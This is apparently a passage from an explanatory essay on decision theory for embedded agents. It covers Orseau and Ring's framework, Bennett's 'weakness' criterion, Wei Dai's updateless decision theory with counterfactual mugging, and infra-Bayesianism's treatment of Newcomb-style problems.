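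Suppose half of all worlds are dangerous and the rest are safe. Designers install a cautious program in 80% of dangerous worlds and 20% of safe ones, and a bold program in the others. The cautious program earns 3 in a dangerous world and 9 in a safe one, while the bold program earns 2 and 8, so caution is better by 1 in both. But conditioning on the designers' choice makes boldness look better, because it gives 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 9 = 4.2 for caution and 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 for boldness. This is the same as the kitten problem, except that a designer makes the choice instead of the agent.

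Wyeth and Hutter grant that the final model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Their doubt seems fair, since a motionless block of four cells is a perfect agent if the utility rewards survival and nothing ever disturbs the agent's corner of the grid. Everything that would make the best program intelligent has to come from ρ and u, and Orseau and Ring themselves say that we know far too little about ρ.

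They also point out that once an environment contains the agent's code, no reward-seeking agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. For any program, some environment always gives that program a reward of 0 and every other program a reward of 1. AIXI's environments can't single out an agent like this, because they respond only to its actions.

### Does a program have a value of its own?

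In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2023) objects to scoring software at all. He writes performance as f_3(f_2(f_1)), where f_1 is the program, f_2 is the interpreter that runs it, and f_3 is the world. The same bits can play chess on one machine and crash on another, so a claim about f_1 alone depends on an unstated f_2. He calls the usual view "computational dualism" because it puts software in the place of Descartes's immaterial mind. His example is AIXI, which can be called the most intelligent agent only if its intelligence is measured with the same universal computer it uses.

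Space-time embedding answers part of this, since the world is the interpreter and V scores the bits together with whatever runs them. The other part remains if ρ is a universal mixture, because someone has to choose the computer that determines which worlds count as simple. *No Selves, No Consciousness* (Bennett, 2026) makes the same objection to the universe mixtures of Meulemans and colleagues.

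Bennett would replace simplicity with "weakness". A policy is a set of statements, and its weakness is the number of consistent sets that contain it, including itself. A learner should pick the weakest policy that fits its examples, because that policy rules out the least. In his simulations, the two criteria led to different policies on about 31% of tasks. When all unseen constraints were equally likely, choosing by simplicity reduced the odds of generalizing correctly by a factor of about 8,000 on average. Choosing by weakness is provably optimal under that assumption, so this result is expected, but it also did much better when the constraints had unequal probabilities.

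Bennett says that weakness doesn't depend on how one encodes the hypotheses. It does depend on the vocabulary, though. If the only available statements are "it is raining" and "it is sunny", and they can't both be true, each has a weakness of 1. Adding "it is drizzling", which is true only in rain, raises the weakness of "it is raining" to 2. Adding "the sky is cloudless" instead would favor "it is sunny". Bennett ties the vocabulary to the system's physical embodiment, which is less arbitrary than picking a computer, but a researcher still has to decide which physical distinctions count.

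### Updateless decision theory

Orseau and Ring leave the choice to a designer, while Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) gives it back to the program. The program has source code S and an input X containing all its memories and observations, and it must return an output. Dai proposes that it should work out what would follow if S returned Y rather than Z on input X.

If S returned Y on input X, any program that calls S with input X would receive Y. A predictor running a different program that always gives the same output as S would change its behavior too. Dai treats the physical universe as a program that runs S, perhaps in many places. The agent returns the output with the highest expected utility across all the universes it might be in.

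An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) never discards the universes that its observations seem to rule out, which is how the theory got its name. Counterfactual mugging, a problem that Vladimir Nesov introduced in 2009 according to *Timeline of decision theory*, shows the difference this makes. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads.

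Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent has $100. An agent that updates on this sees only a loss from paying, while Dai's agent compares both branches. With a perfect predictor, an agent that pays on heads ends up with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses always ends up with $100. More generally, paying is better if it makes the predictor more than one percentage point more likely to expect payment.

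The same method reproduces ordinary learning where learning is useful. Dai considers an urn with five red and five white balls, and an agent that scores points for accurate predictions. After one red ball is drawn, the best prediction is a 4/9 probability that the next ball is red. The agent can find this number without updating any beliefs, by choosing the output after "red" that gives the best average score over all orders in which the balls could be drawn.

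Choosing one output at a time can still fail when several copies have to coordinate. Suppose two copies of S receive the inputs 1 and 2, and they win a prize only if one answers A and the other answers B. Whether A is a good answer to input 1 depends on what S does with input 2, which S hasn't settled yet. A later version of the theory therefore chooses the whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the rule as

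EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) U(E),

where f is a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, E is a possible history of the world, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the program implements f. The program finds the best mapping f* without looking at its input, and then returns f*(X). In the example there are four mappings, and two of them win the prize. As long as both copies break the tie in the same way, they coordinate.

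### Supposing that arithmetic is different

The difficulty is in M(f, E). S implements exactly one mapping, and mathematics determines which one, as in the five-and-ten problem. For every other f, "S implements f" is as false as 2 + 2 = 5, so in standard logic it implies every history. UDT requires sensible and different answers for each of these impossible suppositions.

When the world contains an explicit call to S, one can replace the call with another output. This doesn't work when the world contains something that only has to agree with S. For example, suppose an artificially simple program one-boxes in Newcomb's problem if a certain thousand-digit number N is prime, and that N is prime. A predictor tests N to predict what the program will do. Elsewhere, a lottery machine runs the same test and pays out if N is prime.

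If the program had two-boxed, the predictor should have predicted it. Most people would say that the lottery should still have paid, but both machines agree with the program for the same mathematical reason, so the choice affects both by Dai's account of logical consequences. By the same account, two-boxing would also make N composite, which is not a normal effect of choosing a box.

Dai knew this part was missing. He assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that somehow gives the agent beliefs about the consequences of each output, and called the underlying question an open problem. Neither obvious candidate for the subroutine is reliable, since proofs can be spurious and conditional probabilities can be absurd for very unlikely outputs. Dai also listed as an open problem how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

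A comment under Dai's post suggests that S should imagine its creator writing a table of the best output for every possible input, and then return the entry for X. Another commenter called this "pass the buck" decision theory. The proposal gives the program the viewpoint of Orseau and Ring's designer. The creator can compare tables without contradicting any theorem, because S's code doesn't exist yet. But if the creator is also a deterministic program, which table it writes is a mathematical fact too.

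### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, takes the policy as an input and so avoids questions about the output of a fixed program. It was originally meant to remove the grain of truth assumption. An agent that can't model its whole world may still know something about it, for instance that every second bit is 0. A hypothesis is therefore the set of all probability distributions with the known property. The agent doesn't assign probabilities to the members of this set. It evaluates each policy by its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set, and picks the policy for which this is highest.

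In Newcomb's problem, the environment depends on the agent's policy as well as its actions. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* represents this environment as a set of ordinary environments that don't depend on the policy. Each possible policy has its own environment, in which the predictor has already assumed that the agent follows that policy. If the agent contradicts the assumption, the agent receives unlimited reward, an outcome called Nirvana.

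Assigning infinite reward to the mismatched environments excludes them from the agent's evaluation, because the agent counts only the worst case and infinite reward is never the worst case. The assignment seems backwards because nobody gets infinite reward for surprising a predictor.

Let the visible box contain $1, and let the opaque box contain $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing and nothing otherwise. The predictor is perfect.

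| | Environment assumes one-boxing | Environment assumes two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | ∞ | 10 |
| Two-box | ∞ | 1 | 1 |

The agent one-boxes because the infinite rewards remove the cases where the prediction is wrong, not because it is cautious. Without the infinite rewards, the top row would be 10 and 0 and the bottom row 11 and 1. The worst cases would then be 0 and 1, so the agent would two-box.

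This is largely an elaborate way of crossing out two cells by hand. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves that one can remove Nirvana and work directly with a function from policies to sets of possible outcomes. Keeping Nirvana lets the agent treat its situation as uncertainty about which ordinary environment it is in. With or without Nirvana, somebody has to specify what would follow from each policy.

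The theory also has an update rule that agrees with the agent's original plan. When the agent observes something, it keeps the value of the branches that didn't happen as a constant. In the counterfactual mugging, after the coin lands heads, paying is worth ½ × 0 from the heads branch plus ½ × 10,100 from the tails branch, or 5,050. Refusing is worth 50 + 50 = 100. The agent therefore pays, as UDT does. If there is a single environment that depends on the policy, the optimal policies under the theory are exactly those of UDT. The proof requires that changes to the policy in the very distant future have little effect on the present, which excludes a predictor that fills the box today only if the agent will one-box every day forever.

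### A false prediction that nobody can expose

The device can fail if both boxes are transparent. Suppose a perfect predictor puts $100 in the second box only if it expects the agent to one-box when it sees that the box is full. The first box still holds $1. The agent should plan to one-box if the second box is full and two-box if it is empty, which would earn $100.

But in the environment built on the assumption that the agent always two-boxes, the second box is empty, so under either plan the agent takes both boxes and gets $1. The plans differ only in what the agent does when it sees a full box, which never happens here. The agent therefore never contradicts the assumption or reaches Nirvana, and the worst case for the good plan is $1, the same as for always two-boxing.

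A small chance of error fixes this. If the predictor gets the box wrong 1% of the time, the agent in the mismatched environment sometimes sees a full box, one-boxes and gets infinite reward. Even a 1% chance of infinite reward has infinite expected value, so that environment no longer affects the good plan's value. The plan is then worth 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1 = $99.01, compared with $2 for always two-boxing. For perfect predictors, *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* gets the same effect by letting an event be possible with an infinitely small probability.

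### Who supplies the hypothesis?

*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* reports that the theory also solves the five-and-ten problem at once, but calls such analyses "cheating, in a sense", because they give the agent the correct hypothesis at the start. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes a working program with the same limitation. The program plays Newcomb's problem with the prizes in the table and one-boxes whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, which is optimal. But it is given the prizes and the accuracy beforehand, so it has nothing to learn.

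The program does learn in another experiment, which shows that planning for the worst case can reduce an agent's reward. One of two levers gives a reward more often, but in risky worlds pulling it sometimes loses the agent 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky and an ordinary Bayesian agent believed that only 1% were, its median loss compared with the best policy was about 610, against about 10 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent knew this, it lost 0.4 and the infra-Bayesian agent lost about 40.

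Learning that the environment responds to one's policy is harder than learning about levers. Suppose an agent one-boxes every day and always finds $10. A perfect predictor would produce this record, but so would a careless assistant who fills the box whatever the agent plans to do. If the agent assigns probability q to the predictor, one-boxing is worth $10 and two-boxing is worth q × 1 + (1 − q) × 11 = 11 − 10q dollars. The agent should one-box only if q is above 0.1, and further one-boxing won't change q. It could find out which explanation is right by planning to two-box one day, which would cost it $9 if the predictor is real. The original problem has only one round, so the agent can't run this test first.
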